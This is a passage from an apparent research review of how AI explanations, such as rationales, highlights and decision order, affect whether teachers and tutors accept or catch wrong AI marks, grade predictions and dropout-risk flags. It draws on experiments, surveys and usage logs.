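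Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have given people only an illusion of understanding. They didn't test whether anyone could read the charts better, and participants had no predictions to accept or reject. Some of the texts also promoted the system. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention relevant improvements in accuracy, and readers of its text about a chart for finding faulty circuit boards learned that such charts had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This could increase a reader's trust in the prediction without helping them understand the chart any better.

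### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because researchers compare explained advice with different things. Schemmer and others reported in a 2022 meta-analysis that people did better with explained advice than with no AI, but no better than with unexplained advice. Bansal and colleagues set an even harder test by comparing explanations with showing the AI's confidence. A vendor and a critic can therefore cite compatible results for opposite claims about whether explanations work.

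Which of two explanations works better can also depend on the AI's accuracy. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half of the AI's answers were wrong, which favours explanations that make people sceptical. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates with a more accurate AI, those given one-sided arguments would make more correct judgements than those given two-sided ones once the AI was right more than about 64% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, 71% of their judgements would be correct, compared with 66% for people given two-sided arguments. People given one-sided arguments would still accept more of the wrong answers, and both groups would do much worse than someone who accepted every answer.

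The mazes and the reviews probably gave different results largely because people can check a maze answer more easily. Circuit boards are more like mazes, because the chart shows an inspector where to look and she can see for herself whether a component is missing. Stakes also matter. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment, the drawn route reduced over-reliance, and so did larger bonuses. Results from participants with little reason to care may therefore exaggerate how often people accept bad advice at work.

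Finally, the same data can support opposite conclusions depending on the measure. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. One-sided arguments reduced false trust from 47.3% to 43.9%, but people also accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, up from 54.2%. Both changes occurred because people accepted a few more wrong answers but many more right ones. The second measure is more useful to a school that wants teachers to catch a marking tool's errors.

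### How closely the experiments resemble a teacher's work

Marking and judging at-risk flags differ from these experiments in different ways:

| | The experiments | Marking | At-risk flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is better at the task | Often about equal, or the AI | Often the teacher, if she has time | Each has information the other lacks |
| Can the user check the advice? | Easily in some mazes, hardly at all for exam problems | Yes, by reading the pupil's work | Not until the pupil passes or fails |
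| Share of advice that is wrong | 16% to 50% where researchers fixed it | Depends on the task, and may be much lower | Can be more than half |
| What a mistake costs the user | Usually a few cents | Complaints, and an unfair mark for the pupil | Wasted effort, or a pupil without help |

The experiments most like marking are those on birds and book reviews, where people could recognise many of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI do well together when the people are better than the AI is also encouraging, but it applies less as marking tools improve. If a tool is wrong on only one answer in 50, a teacher who has agreed with it 49 times may stop checking, and an experiment in which a quarter of the advice is wrong can't show how she would behave.

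Thinking first would probably reduce over-reliance in marking too, but it takes time. A teacher marking 60 essays on six criteria would spend three hours waiting if each suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, and she would save no time if she had to give her own mark first. Showing the suggestion only on request takes less time, and it did about as well as the other two designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. A school could also reserve the slower designs for borderline grades.

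The participants also differ from teachers. Many were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for about 15 minutes. In the 2026 meta-analysis, such workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments with them may underestimate what a motivated professional can do with advice. But a teacher working late in the evening has less time per decision than someone doing a single short task.

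The biggest difference between these experiments and at-risk flags is what the user knows. Participants and the AI usually worked from the same review, photo or maze. Röber and colleagues varied this, but they gave participants less information than usual by hiding three of the ten facts about some houses. A teacher often knows things about a pupil that aren't in the system's data, and none of these experiments tested whether an explanation helps people combine such knowledge with the system's advice.

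## Experiments with teachers and tutors

A few researchers have given educators advice from an AI and recorded which advice was wrong and what the educators did with it. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing explanations. They held the AI's accuracy constant, varied what participants saw beside its verdict, and compared trained tutors with members of the public.

### Judging praise with a rationale or highlights

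The task was to decide whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. By the standard the researchers taught, effective praise is sincere, prompt and specific, and credits the pupil's effort rather than ability, so "Good job" doesn't qualify. The researchers collected 216 replies that tutors had given in a simulated conversation with a pupil who had just solved a mathematics problem. Two senior tutors judged 155 of the replies effective and 61 ineffective, with a learning scientist settling their disagreements.

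The participants were 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers for research. After a short lesson on praise, each of them judged 20 replies in each of five conditions. GPT-4 supplied the labels ("effective" or "not effective"), the written rationales and the highlights. The researchers chose the replies so that 16 of the 20 labels in each condition were right. The tutors' results were:

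| What tutors saw | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 51.6% | 25.1% | 6.7 |
| Label | 70.3% | 66.0% | 20.6% | 5.9 |
| Label and rationale | 72.6% | 75.0% | 15.6% | 10.3 |
| Label and highlights | 70.7% | 65.4% | 20.2% | 11.1 |
| Label, rationale and highlights | 72.9% | 71.8% | 16.0% | 11.9 |

Tutors in the first row saw no advice, so the two reliance columns there show how often they were wrong on the replies the AI got wrong and on those it got right.

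Across all 95 participants, rationales significantly reduced under-reliance and significantly increased over-reliance. Highlights had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly affected accuracy, and both made people slower.

The tutors' figures show how the two effects of a rationale partly cancel out. Putting their rates of under-reliance (u) and over-reliance (o) into the formula for final accuracy, p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o), with the AI's accuracy p at 0.8, gives:

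- Label only: 0.8 × 0.794 + 0.2 × 0.340 = 0.703
- Label and rationale: 0.8 × 0.844 + 0.2 × 0.250 = 0.725

These accuracies match the ones Chen and colleagues measured, apart from rounding. The rationale lowered u by 0.050 and raised o by 0.090, so it improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than 0.090 / (0.050 + 0.090) = 64% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, tutors who see rationales make 22 more right decisions per 1,000 than tutors who don't. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, they would make six fewer right decisions per 1,000.

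Those 22 decisions require about an hour and a quarter of extra reading, because the rationales add about 4.5 seconds to each of the 1,000 judgements. A tutor who accepted every label without reading anything would be right 800 times, 75 more than the tutors with rationales.

The rationales also don't seem to have helped tutors tell right labels from wrong ones. Without any advice, tutors gave the same answer as the AI on 75% of the replies it got right and 52% of those it got wrong, a difference of 23 percentage points. When tutors saw the AI's label, the figures were 79% and 66%, a difference of 13 points. When they also saw the rationale, the figures were 84% and 75%, a difference of nine points. The drop from 13 to nine points is small enough to be chance, and such differences tend to shrink as both rates approach 100%. Still, a rationale that helped tutors judge the AI should have made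 the difference larger.

### Only four wrong labels per condition

Each participant saw four wrong labels in each condition, so a person's over-reliance rate could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Across the 47 tutors, the rise from 66% to 75% amounts to about 17 more mistakes in 188 judgements.

The statistical evidence for the effect is better than this suggests, because it comes from all 95 participants and includes the two conditions with highlights. On average across all of this data, rationales raised over-reliance by about six points and lowered under-reliance by about three, which gives a threshold of about 66%, close to the figure for the tutors alone. But both effects are uncertain, and by a rough calculation the true threshold could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. The AI's accuracy of 80% is within that range, so it isn't surprising that the change in accuracy was not significant.

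A bigger problem is that the replies were hard to judge. Tutors without AI got 52% of them wrong, no better than chance, and the two senior tutors hadn't always agreed about them either (their agreement score was 0.76, where 1 is perfect). Some of the AI's "mistakes" may therefore have been defensible opinions about borderline praise, and a tutor persuaded by the rationale wasn't necessarily careless. A marking tool that rejects a plainly correct answer makes a much clearer error. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations did no harm on book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's errors unaided.

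The mix of errors was also unusual. The AI was wrong about three of the nine replies it rejected as ineffective praise, but only one of the 11 it approved. A tutor who knew this could have accepted the approvals and spent her time on the rejections. She could have learned it by reading one sentence, whereas the rationales added several seconds per reply.

The scores that Chen and colleagues report for GPT-4 imply about 18 wrongful approvals and 7 wrongful rejections over the whole collection, but participants mostly saw wrongful rejections. The experiment can't show whether rationales have the same effect on both kinds of error.

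The experiment may also have been an unfair test of highlights. GPT-4 highlighted the words it classified as meeting the standard for effective praise. Most of its errors were rejections, and when it rejected a reply, there was presumably little to highlight. So the finding that highlights had no effect on over-reliance may not apply to a tool that highlights the words behind both acceptances and rejections.

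### Reasons for marks

Judging praise is a small part of teaching. Two 2025 studies by overlapping teams tested explanations for marking. *Can AI support human grading?*, by Li, Raković and colleagues, examined highlighted words and confidence scores for marking short answers. Zeng and colleagues' earlier comparison of highlighted words couldn't show whether seeing a model's highlights improves markers' decisions. *When AI explains in natural language*, by Li, Shan and colleagues, compared written rationales with highlighted words and with no AI.

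Keulemans and colleagues drew on both studies and a master's thesis when they designed their essay-marking prototype. They preferred rationales to highlights and concluded that educators see little value in a bare confidence figure. This is understandable, since a teacher can't tell from "72% confident" what the uncertainty is about.

But software can use a confidence figure even if teachers don't like reading it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2025), novice and expert graders marked essays with the help of a language model, and their performance and efficiency improved most on the essays where the model was less confident. Those essays may also be hard for people, which would leave more room for improvement even though the model's advice should be worst there. A marking tool could put such essays at the top of the teacher's pile without showing her the figure.

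According to Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators' grading and feedback practices*, a software vendor's short summary of the study by Li, Shan and colleagues, written rationales had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect of written rationales |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of marks | No significant improvement |
| Quality of feedback to students | Significantly better than with highlights or no AI |
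| Satisfaction and willingness to use | Much higher |
| Later marking without AI | Better assessment practices after earlier use of AI explanations |

The summary doesn't report the size of any of these effects, so the improvement in accuracy could have been worthwhile but too uncertain to confirm, or close to zero. Claire Labs says that rationales had "greater potential" than highlights to improve accuracy, but an effect that the study couldn't distinguish from chance isn't a good reason for a school to buy a tool.

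The improvement in feedback is more convincing but has a simple explanation. A rationale such as "names the force but not its direction" is almost a comment to the pupil already, so the marker can copy it, while three highlighted words give her much less to copy. Better feedback is a benefit, and perhaps a sufficient reason to provide rationales, but it doesn't show that the markers examined the AI's marks more carefully. Neither does satisfaction, because people can prefer a tool that gives them ready-made sentences whether or not its marks are right.

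The effect on later marking could matter most. If rationales teach people to apply a mark scheme, part of their value appears only after teachers stop reading them, and an experiment that counts accepted suggestions won't measure it. But markers could also learn the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI gives marks for the word "friction" even if the pupil hasn't understood the concept. A marker who learns this from 50 rationales will keep doing it without the AI, perhaps more confidently. To detect this, researchers would have to test markers later on the kinds of answer that the AI gets wrong, and compare their marks with those of independent experts. Claire Labs notes that the long-term effects need further research.

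The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* reports on a randomised trial that measured the effect on students. In a large economics course, teaching assistants used FeedbackWriter, a tool that suggested judgements and comments they could adopt, edit or discard. Students revised their essays better after receiving this feedback. The trial didn't compare the tool with and without explanations, so the benefit could have come from the suggestions alone.

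The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements on the marking criteria, but agreement alone doesn't show how well they checked them.

### Harsh and lenient errors

In theory, a teacher will catch a wrong mark if the evidence against it is easy to check. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers such evidence and varied who had supposedly assigned the mark.

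*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work in their own field, a checklist showing which parts were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The mark was too harsh for some teachers, whose piece of work deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, whose piece deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that an AI system had given the mark and others that a human colleague had. Each teacher then gave a final mark.

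When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' final marks were 22% further from the correct mark if they thought the 5 came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. When the 5 was too lenient, the supposed source made no significant difference.

A relative figure like 22% can mean a large or a small effect. A teacher who leaves the 5 unchanged is 3 marks below the correct 8. If teachers in the AI group had been 3 marks out on average, those in the other group would have been about 2.5 marks out, and the pupil would have lost an extra half a mark because of the AI label. If teachers corrected most of the error and were 1 mark out with a human label, the extra loss would be 0.2 marks. Both losses are modest for a single answer, but they add up over an exam if a tool regularly marks too low.

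The teachers also rated the supposed marker's ability, comprehension, fairness, good intent and responsibility. Perceived ability and responsibility accounted for more than half of the effect of the AI label on harsh marks, and the researchers think that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. When the AI was lenient, teachers rated it worse on all five qualities and overrode it. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they couldn't assign the ratings at random, so a teacher who had decided to keep the 5 might have rated the AI as competent to justify her decision.

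These teachers generally said that AI was less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most didn't want to use it for marking. Its harsh marks affected pupils despite this distrust, so a questionnaire about trust would have falsely reassured the school.

The checklist let teachers verify the mark in Fok and Weld's sense, since they could count the correct parts and see that 5 was wrong. Yet the AI label still influenced them, so making a mark easy to check doesn't remove the influence of its source.

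Every teacher saw the checklist, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless. Without the checklist, the errors might have been much larger and the AI label might have mattered more. The checklist also described the student's work without giving reasons for the mark of 5. A rationale from the AI could have increased the errors by giving teachers reasons to keep the mark, or reduced them by including an obviously false claim.

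Since all the marks were wrong, the researchers also couldn't measure under-reliance. If an AI label makes teachers more willing to accept harsh marks that are correct, whether it does more good than harm would depend on how often the tool's harsh marks are correct.

Goulas and colleagues registered a further experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, in October 2025. They plan to vary contextual and explanatory cues. One of the main outcomes is how often teachers accept AI advice when it is right and when it is wrong, and the researchers also plan to measure workload. The results could answer the question that the checklist experiment leaves open.

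Anyone who tests a marking tool should report whether it tends to mark too high or too low, as well as how large its errors are. The AI in AlGhamdi's test, for example, tended to mark higher than the lecturer. If teachers elsewhere behave like those in Greece, they would be more likely to correct that tool than an equally inaccurate one that marked too low.

### Does expertise help?

One might expect experienced educators to make better use of advice than other people. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment on praise, and called it a paradox of expertise:

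| | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Over-reliance with label | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Under-reliance with label | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Over-reliance with label and rationale | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Under-reliance with label and rationale | 15.6% | 11.5% |

With only the label, tutors accepted less of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Since 80% of the advice was right, this lowered their accuracy. Averaged over all five conditions, the tutors' accuracy was 71.2%, significantly lower than the Prolific participants' 74.7%.

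But the first row of the table undermines the idea of a paradox. Without AI, the tutors were no better at the task than the Prolific participants, who had taken the same short lesson on praise. The tutors had professional training, but by this measure they weren't experts at judging praise. They were more willing to disagree with the AI but no more likely to be right when they did. If each group kept relying on the AI as often as it did in the experiment, the tutors' scepticism would be an advantage only with an AI that was right less than 57% of the time.

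The tutors were also younger than the Prolific participants, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. Chen and colleagues used convenience sampling to recruit both groups.

A real expert would need to be good at the cases that the AI gets wrong, but the tutors working alone got only 48% of those right. If they had known when to follow the AI and when to use their own answer, they would have been right on about 90% of the replies (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.484). That is better than the AI's 80%, so complementary performance was possible, but the tutors never averaged more than 73% with any kind of explanation.

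A chemistry teacher marking answers about moles could be in a much better position than these tutors, but Chen and colleagues' experiment can't test this because the AI did better than both groups.

The rationale raised over-reliance by nine points among the tutors and four among the Prolific participants, and with a rationale alone, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Perhaps people who resist a bare label are more easily persuaded by reasons. But the narrowing may have been chance, because the groups differed again when participants saw both rationales and highlights, with over-reliance of 72% for tutors and 84% for the others.

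In the Greek experiment, the teachers who deferred most to harsh AI marks were younger, more educated and more confident with technology. Confidence with technology doesn't imply skill in marking, and it may make an AI's marks seem more authoritative. Humanities teachers also deferred slightly more than mathematics and science teachers, perhaps because their marking relies more on judgement. Differences between subgroups often fail to hold up in later studies, so a school shouldn't choose its reviewers by age or degree. But these results are a reason not to leave the checking to whichever teacher is keenest on AI.

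### Deciding before or after seeing the AI's answer

*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helped 59 trainee teachers to decide before seeing the AI's answer.

The trainees predicted students' final grades from eight facts, including absences, weekly study time, past failures and the grades for the first two terms. A random forest also predicted each grade, and the trainees saw its predictions without explanations. Twenty-nine trainees saw the prediction before they decided. The other 30 decided first, then saw the prediction and could change their minds. Each trainee made 25 predictions without learning the right answers. After each one, they rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decision from 1 to 7.

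| | AI's prediction first | Own decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when agreeing with the AI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average error when disagreeing | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Trust when agreeing | 6.04 | 5.89 |
| Trust when disagreeing | 4.41 | 4.12 |
| Confidence when agreeing | 5.93 | 5.68 |
| Confidence when disagreeing | 5.94 | 5.26 |

The order made no significant difference to the size of the errors. Any benefit of deciding first should be largest when the person and the AI disagree. In those cases, the trainees who decided first were 0.17 grade points closer to the truth, but this difference wasn't significant either. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because a trainee who saw the prediction first and still disagreed had already resisted its influence, and the disagreements in the two groups may have involved different students.

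Other features of the study also weaken the null result. The second-term grade is usually a good guide to the final grade, and the average error was under one grade point, so there wasn't much room for improvement. The researchers also removed outliers, which left only errors of 0 to 4 points. If the random forest was badly wrong about some students and misled people, those cases were the most likely to be removed.

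Wang, Ni and colleagues don't report how accurate the random forest was, or how often the trainees followed its predictions when they were wrong, so readers can't calculate over-reliance from the results. Buçinca and colleagues found that thinking first had almost no effect on overall accuracy but clearly reduced over-reliance. It could have reduced over-reliance here too without noticeably changing the average error.

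The order did affect confidence. Trainees who decided before seeing the prediction became less confident when the AI disagreed, while those who saw the prediction first were just as confident when they disagreed with it as when they agreed. Wang, Ni and colleagues treat the drop in confidence as a problem and suggest that systems should protect users' confidence with timely, interpretable feedback when the user and the AI disagree.

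This probably wouldn't improve decisions. If a teacher predicts a grade of 12 and a reasonably accurate system independently predicts 8, she should become less sure of the 12. In the researchers' statistical model, higher confidence went with larger errors. It also went with higher trust in the AI, which went with smaller errors, but this offset only part of the association (0.54 − 0.68 × 0.58 ≈ 0.15). These figures are correlations among 59 people and don't show that confidence caused the errors, but they suggest that an explanation could restore a teacher's confidence without improving her decision.

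Rastogi and others, whom Wang, Ni and colleagues cite, attributed poor predictions of student performance to anchoring on an AI's answer that was already on the screen. Anchoring may therefore be a problem in this kind of task, even though this experiment didn't find a benefit from deciding first. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang, Ni and colleagues varied the order and the explanation together, so it is still unclear whether a rationale does less harm when a teacher has already written down her own mark.

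### Which results depend on old models

Chen and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models are much more capable. A better model wouldn't have changed how much wrong advice participants saw, because the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 80%, but it could have changed the rationales. A newer model might defend a wrong label more persuasively, which would increase over-reliance, or write a more specific rationale that is easier to check, which would reduce it.

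Suppose the tutors' rates of reliance stayed the same but the AI became more accurate. In 1,000 judgements, the results would be:

| | 80% accurate AI | 95% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions with label | 703 | 771 |
| Right decisions with label and rationale | 725 | 814 |
| Right decisions if tutors accept every label | 800 | 950 |
| AI errors caught with label | 68 of 200 | 17 of 50 |
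| AI errors caught with label and rationale | 50 of 200 | 12 or 13 of 50 |

With the more accurate AI, the school would get better results without the tutors, who would overturn 148 right labels to catch 12 or 13 wrong ones. This holds even though the rationale adds more right decisions than before (43 instead of 22). In practice the rates would probably change, because tutors who see fewer errors would learn to accept more of the advice. That would save many right labels, but the tutors would probably also miss more of the remaining errors.

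The researchers in the Greek experiment chose the mark of 5 themselves, so the result didn't depend on any model. It depended on what teachers believed about AI at the time, and the difference between harsh and lenient marks may change as those beliefs change. If teachers come to regard AI as an accurate marker, for instance, they might start to defer to its lenient marks too. The trainees' experiment on order used a random forest, which developers still commonly use for tables of student data, so better language models are no reason to discount its results.

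The results on highlights are the most likely to be out of date. Li, Raković and colleagues tested highlighting the words that a scoring model attended to, which doesn't show why those words matter. A current language model can put a phrase from Ana's answer next to the line of the mark scheme that the phrase fails to meet, and a teacher can check whether the two conflict. This display is more like the drawn route through a maze than a highlighted word. An experiment on it would need far more than four wrong marks per teacher.

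## What teachers report, and what records of use show

Experiments show how teachers respond to cases that researchers have chosen. Surveys can reach thousands of teachers, and software logs show what teachers do with AI in their own classes. But neither usually records which of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so it is hard to tell whether explanations help teachers reject them.

### Explanations that chemistry teachers understand

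In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance*, Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025) build on Hoff and Bashir's model of trust in automation. They propose that explanations raise teachers' trust by making a system understandable, and that teachers who trust a system accept more of its recommendations. They tested this by showing several kinds of explanation to each of 41 working chemistry teachers. Understandability, trust and acceptance were all positively correlated, consistent with the model. Teachers found domain-driven explanations, which are framed in terms of the subject, easier to understand than data-driven ones.

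The comparison between kinds of explanation is the more reliable result because the same teachers saw both kinds. It also fits the GrouPer interviews, where one teacher wanted a sentence about how a group had answered instead of a chart of importance scores.

The correlations are harder to interpret, because a teacher who is keen on AI may give high ratings for understanding, trust and acceptance whatever the explanation contains. If enough teachers do this, the three ratings will be correlated even if no explanation changed anyone's trust. Acceptance could also lead to understanding, rather than result from it, since a teacher who already thinks that Ana needs more work on moles will find the reasons for recommending it easy to follow.

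Even if understanding does raise acceptance, the extra recommendations that teachers accept may be wrong ones.

The study found that teachers' views on teaching and how much work the system might save them also influence whether they adopt it. A teacher who opposes grouping pupils by ability may understand why the system recommends it and still reject the recommendation. A measure of acceptance would count this against the explanation, even though it helped the teacher understand the recommendation.

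Someone also has to write domain-driven explanations. In *Human Experts Vs. LLMs*, 16 chemistry teachers compared explanations of pupils' knowledge profiles by ChatGPT and by human experts, without knowing which were which. They generally preferred ChatGPT's explanations of simple patterns of answers and the experts' explanations of complex ones. But busy teachers need less help with simple patterns, which they can often interpret themselves. The researchers warn that relying on language models to write these explanations may disadvantage pupils whose knowledge is more complex.

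*Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, reviewed 22 studies from 2015 to 2025 and found a similar gap between technical explainability and usability in teaching. The reviewers analysed each study on four dimensions: whether the algorithm was transparent, whether its output made sense in teaching terms, whether the dashboard served a goal and how much control the user had. A dashboard could do well on all four and still lead teachers to accept wrong predictions.

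### What trust surveys ask

The larger surveys are about AI in general, not particular explanations. In 2023, Viberg and colleagues surveyed schoolteachers in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, reports that teachers who understood AI better and felt more capable of using it saw more benefits, had fewer concerns and trusted it more. Trust also varied with cultural factors, such as how much people try to avoid uncertainty.

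Understanding AI in general is different from understanding why a system flagged Ana, so the link between teachers' understanding of AI and their trust in it doesn't show that explanations will raise trust. If the link is causal at all, it supports training teachers more than it supports putting an explanation beside every flag. The trust that comes with confidence also isn't always well placed. In the Greek marking experiment, the teachers who deferred most to harsh AI marks were relatively confident with technology.

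The wording of a questionnaire can also assume that understanding a tool increases trust in it. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) studies an AI tool that helps teachers in low-resource schools prepare lesson plans. One item in its questionnaire asks teachers how far they agree, on a seven-point scale, that they will trust an AI tool more the better they understand how it makes decisions. But a teacher who learns that a marking tool gives marks for keywords should trust it less. If a teacher thinks her trust would depend on what she learned, the nearest option is "neither agree nor disagree", which would make her look indifferent to explanations.

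Another item measures whether teachers trust an AI's recommendations as much as a fellow teacher's, but the Greek teachers' opinions on this poorly predicted how they treated harsh marks.

A single trust score also leaves out a lot. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026) found that teachers saw both benefits and risks in AI and that their views varied by country, which is a reason not to generalise from a survey in one place. One teacher who scores 4 out of 7 for trust may have no strong opinion, while another with the same score may trust a tool completely on spelling but not at all on the quality of an argument. An explanation is likely to affect them differently.

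Surveys also don't show why some teachers resist AI. *To Advance AI Use in Education, Focus on Understanding Educators* points out that the cause could be a lack of explanations or something more basic, such as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when algorithms do better than people. Providing explanations may help in the first case, but teachers who are averse to algorithms may read a good explanation and still prefer their own judgement.

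### Over-reliance as a habit

*Exploring psychological pathways to pedagogical AI overreliance among Chinese teachers* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,457 teachers and found that over-reliance on AI was associated with flow (being smoothly absorbed in using the AI) and with emotional attachment to it. Trust had no direct effect, although theories of trust in automation suggest that teachers who trust AI too much will rely on it too much.

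"No direct effect" means that trust didn't help to predict over-reliance once the statistical model took the other factors into account. The two may still be related. Cui and colleagues also define over-reliance differently from researchers who measure it by counting wrong decisions. In follow-up interviews with 16 teachers, it appeared as a gradual loss of independence as using AI became a comfortable routine. By this definition, a teacher who gets every worksheet from an AI may be over-reliant even if all the worksheets are good, while one who uses AI once a year and accepts a wrong flag is not.

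Still, the finding is a problem for explanations meant to correct teachers' trust. If teachers stop checking because the work is going smoothly, telling them how the system works may change their opinion of it without changing what they do. Interrupting them might work better, for example by asking for their own view first. But teachers in the survey who thought AI reduced their workload generally reported more flow and attachment, so the time savings that attract teachers to a tool may also make them dependent on it.

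### How often teachers change AI feedback

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 feedback drafts that language models wrote for 117 teachers on Tutoria, a platform for marking short written answers. The data came from earlier controlled studies and from ordinary classes, including chemistry lessons in Brazilian high schools. The teacher first tags an answer or parts of it as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The model uses these tags to draft a comment for the pupil, which the teacher can send unchanged, edit or replace.

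Teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. They had judged each answer themselves before the model wrote anything, so sending a draft unchanged meant accepting only its wording and its account of the answer. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily show careless checking, but it would be more worrying for a tool that suggests marks.

Fifty-seven of the teachers never changed a draft, but many of them may have reviewed very few, so this is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so at least one teacher must have reviewed more than 140. A teacher who changes 22% of drafts in the long run has a 47% chance of changing none of her first three (0.78³). Teachers still differed widely. A quarter changed more than a third of their drafts, and the top tenth changed about two-thirds or more.

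The drafts that teachers revised were longer and more often contained explanations:

| | Left unchanged | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drafts | 1,050 | 299 |
| Average length of the AI's draft | 42 words | 48 words |
| Share that gave explanations or strategies, not just corrections | 42% | 60% |

The last row counts identical drafts only once. By the same counts, teachers revised 28% of the drafts with explanations or strategies and 16% of those that mainly gave a correction. The average length fell from 48 words to 41 after revision.

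These explanations were for pupils, so the results don't show what teachers would do with explanations written for teachers. But the results fit the complaints of the Belgian teaching assistants who found six short rationales per essay too much to read. Teachers also made revisions that weren't about length. One replaced a message of congratulation with a comment that the answer was generic and incomplete. Another added a warning about plagiarism, which the model probably couldn't have produced because its prompt contained only the question, the pupil's answer and the teacher's tag.

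Borchers and colleagues also trained models to predict from a draft's text whether a teacher would revise it. The best model reached an AUC of 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.77. The researchers suggest that software could use better predictions to show teachers which drafts probably need work. However, a model trained this way predicts which drafts teachers change, not which drafts are wrong, so it will also miss any kind of mistake that teachers usually overlook.

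### AI marking in Washington State classrooms

In spring 2025, 21 teachers in Washington State tried Colleague AI, a classroom platform, for seven weeks. Nineteen of them used its marking feature on 936 pieces of work from 33 classrooms. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the teachers distrusted the AI's scores, but the platform's logs show that the AI scored a median of 92.2% of the submitted work.

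The logs don't establish that teachers were relying on something they say they distrust, although this looks like another case of it. Both teachers and pupils could ask the AI for a score, and the 92.2% counts scores that the AI produced, not scores that teachers kept. The researchers had also asked each teacher to set two assessments on the platform. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same pilot, reports that the teachers volunteered and were paid. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind the platform, and the teachers were helping to improve it. The logs therefore come from a supported trial, and teachers who buy the product may use it differently.

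The teachers' comments are more informative. The platform gave each pupil a score and written feedback, which served as a kind of rationale. A marine biology teacher found the feedback fairly accurate but said the platform "seemed inconsistent in terms of how it attached numbers" to it. The AI had marked some pupils out of 20 and others out of 10, although she had specified 10. An English teacher's pupils asked why such positive feedback came with a low score. In these cases, the written feedback made a problem with the score easier to see.

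Comparing the written feedback with the score reveals an error only when the two disagree. An AI that misreads an argument may write critical feedback and give a low score to match, and a reader who compares the two will find nothing wrong. A developer can also have the model adjust its feedback to fit the score, which removes the disagreement without making the score more accurate.

Thirteen of the 19 teachers returned a survey about the marking feature. With each teacher counting equally, 57% said the feedback was clear and actionable, 24% found it vague or unhelpful and 18% found it incorrect or misleading. Eighteen percent of 13 is between two and three teachers, so another group could easily have given quite different figures.

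Liu and colleagues found that teachers who had used AI to teach before, and who expected it to be useful, were more likely to keep refining its feedback. So teachers who expect a tool to be useful don't necessarily check it less. They may know better what it can do, or have more patience with it. The study was small, and the researchers relied on logs and teachers' own accounts and did not observe lessons.

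### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's dropout early-warning system, DEWS, is an older and much larger case. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) reports that schools received a list of their pupils twice a year, with each name marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high. The list was used mainly by school counsellors, to decide which new high-school pupils to attend to first.

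*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data. Almost 97% of pupils with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 70% of those with a high-risk (red) label and about 90% of all pupils in the state. A red label therefore meant a 30% chance of not graduating on time, three times the average. But most pupils with red labels did graduate on time, so a counsellor who judged the system by these pupils' outcomes would see more false alarms than correct warnings.

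Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the line between two risk categories. These pupils are nearly identical apart from the label, so if those with the higher-risk label graduate more often, the likely reason is the label or what schools did because of it. They estimated that the higher-risk label increased the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The effect could be zero or large enough to matter, and the result was no clearer among schools that actively used the system.

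The comparison tests only the labels. Schools saw the separate ratings for attendance, behaviour and so on for pupils on both sides of the line, so it can't show whether those explanations helped. It also applies only to pupils near the line. The labels may have affected pupils with the very worst scores differently, because counsellors may already have known about them or been able to help them more.

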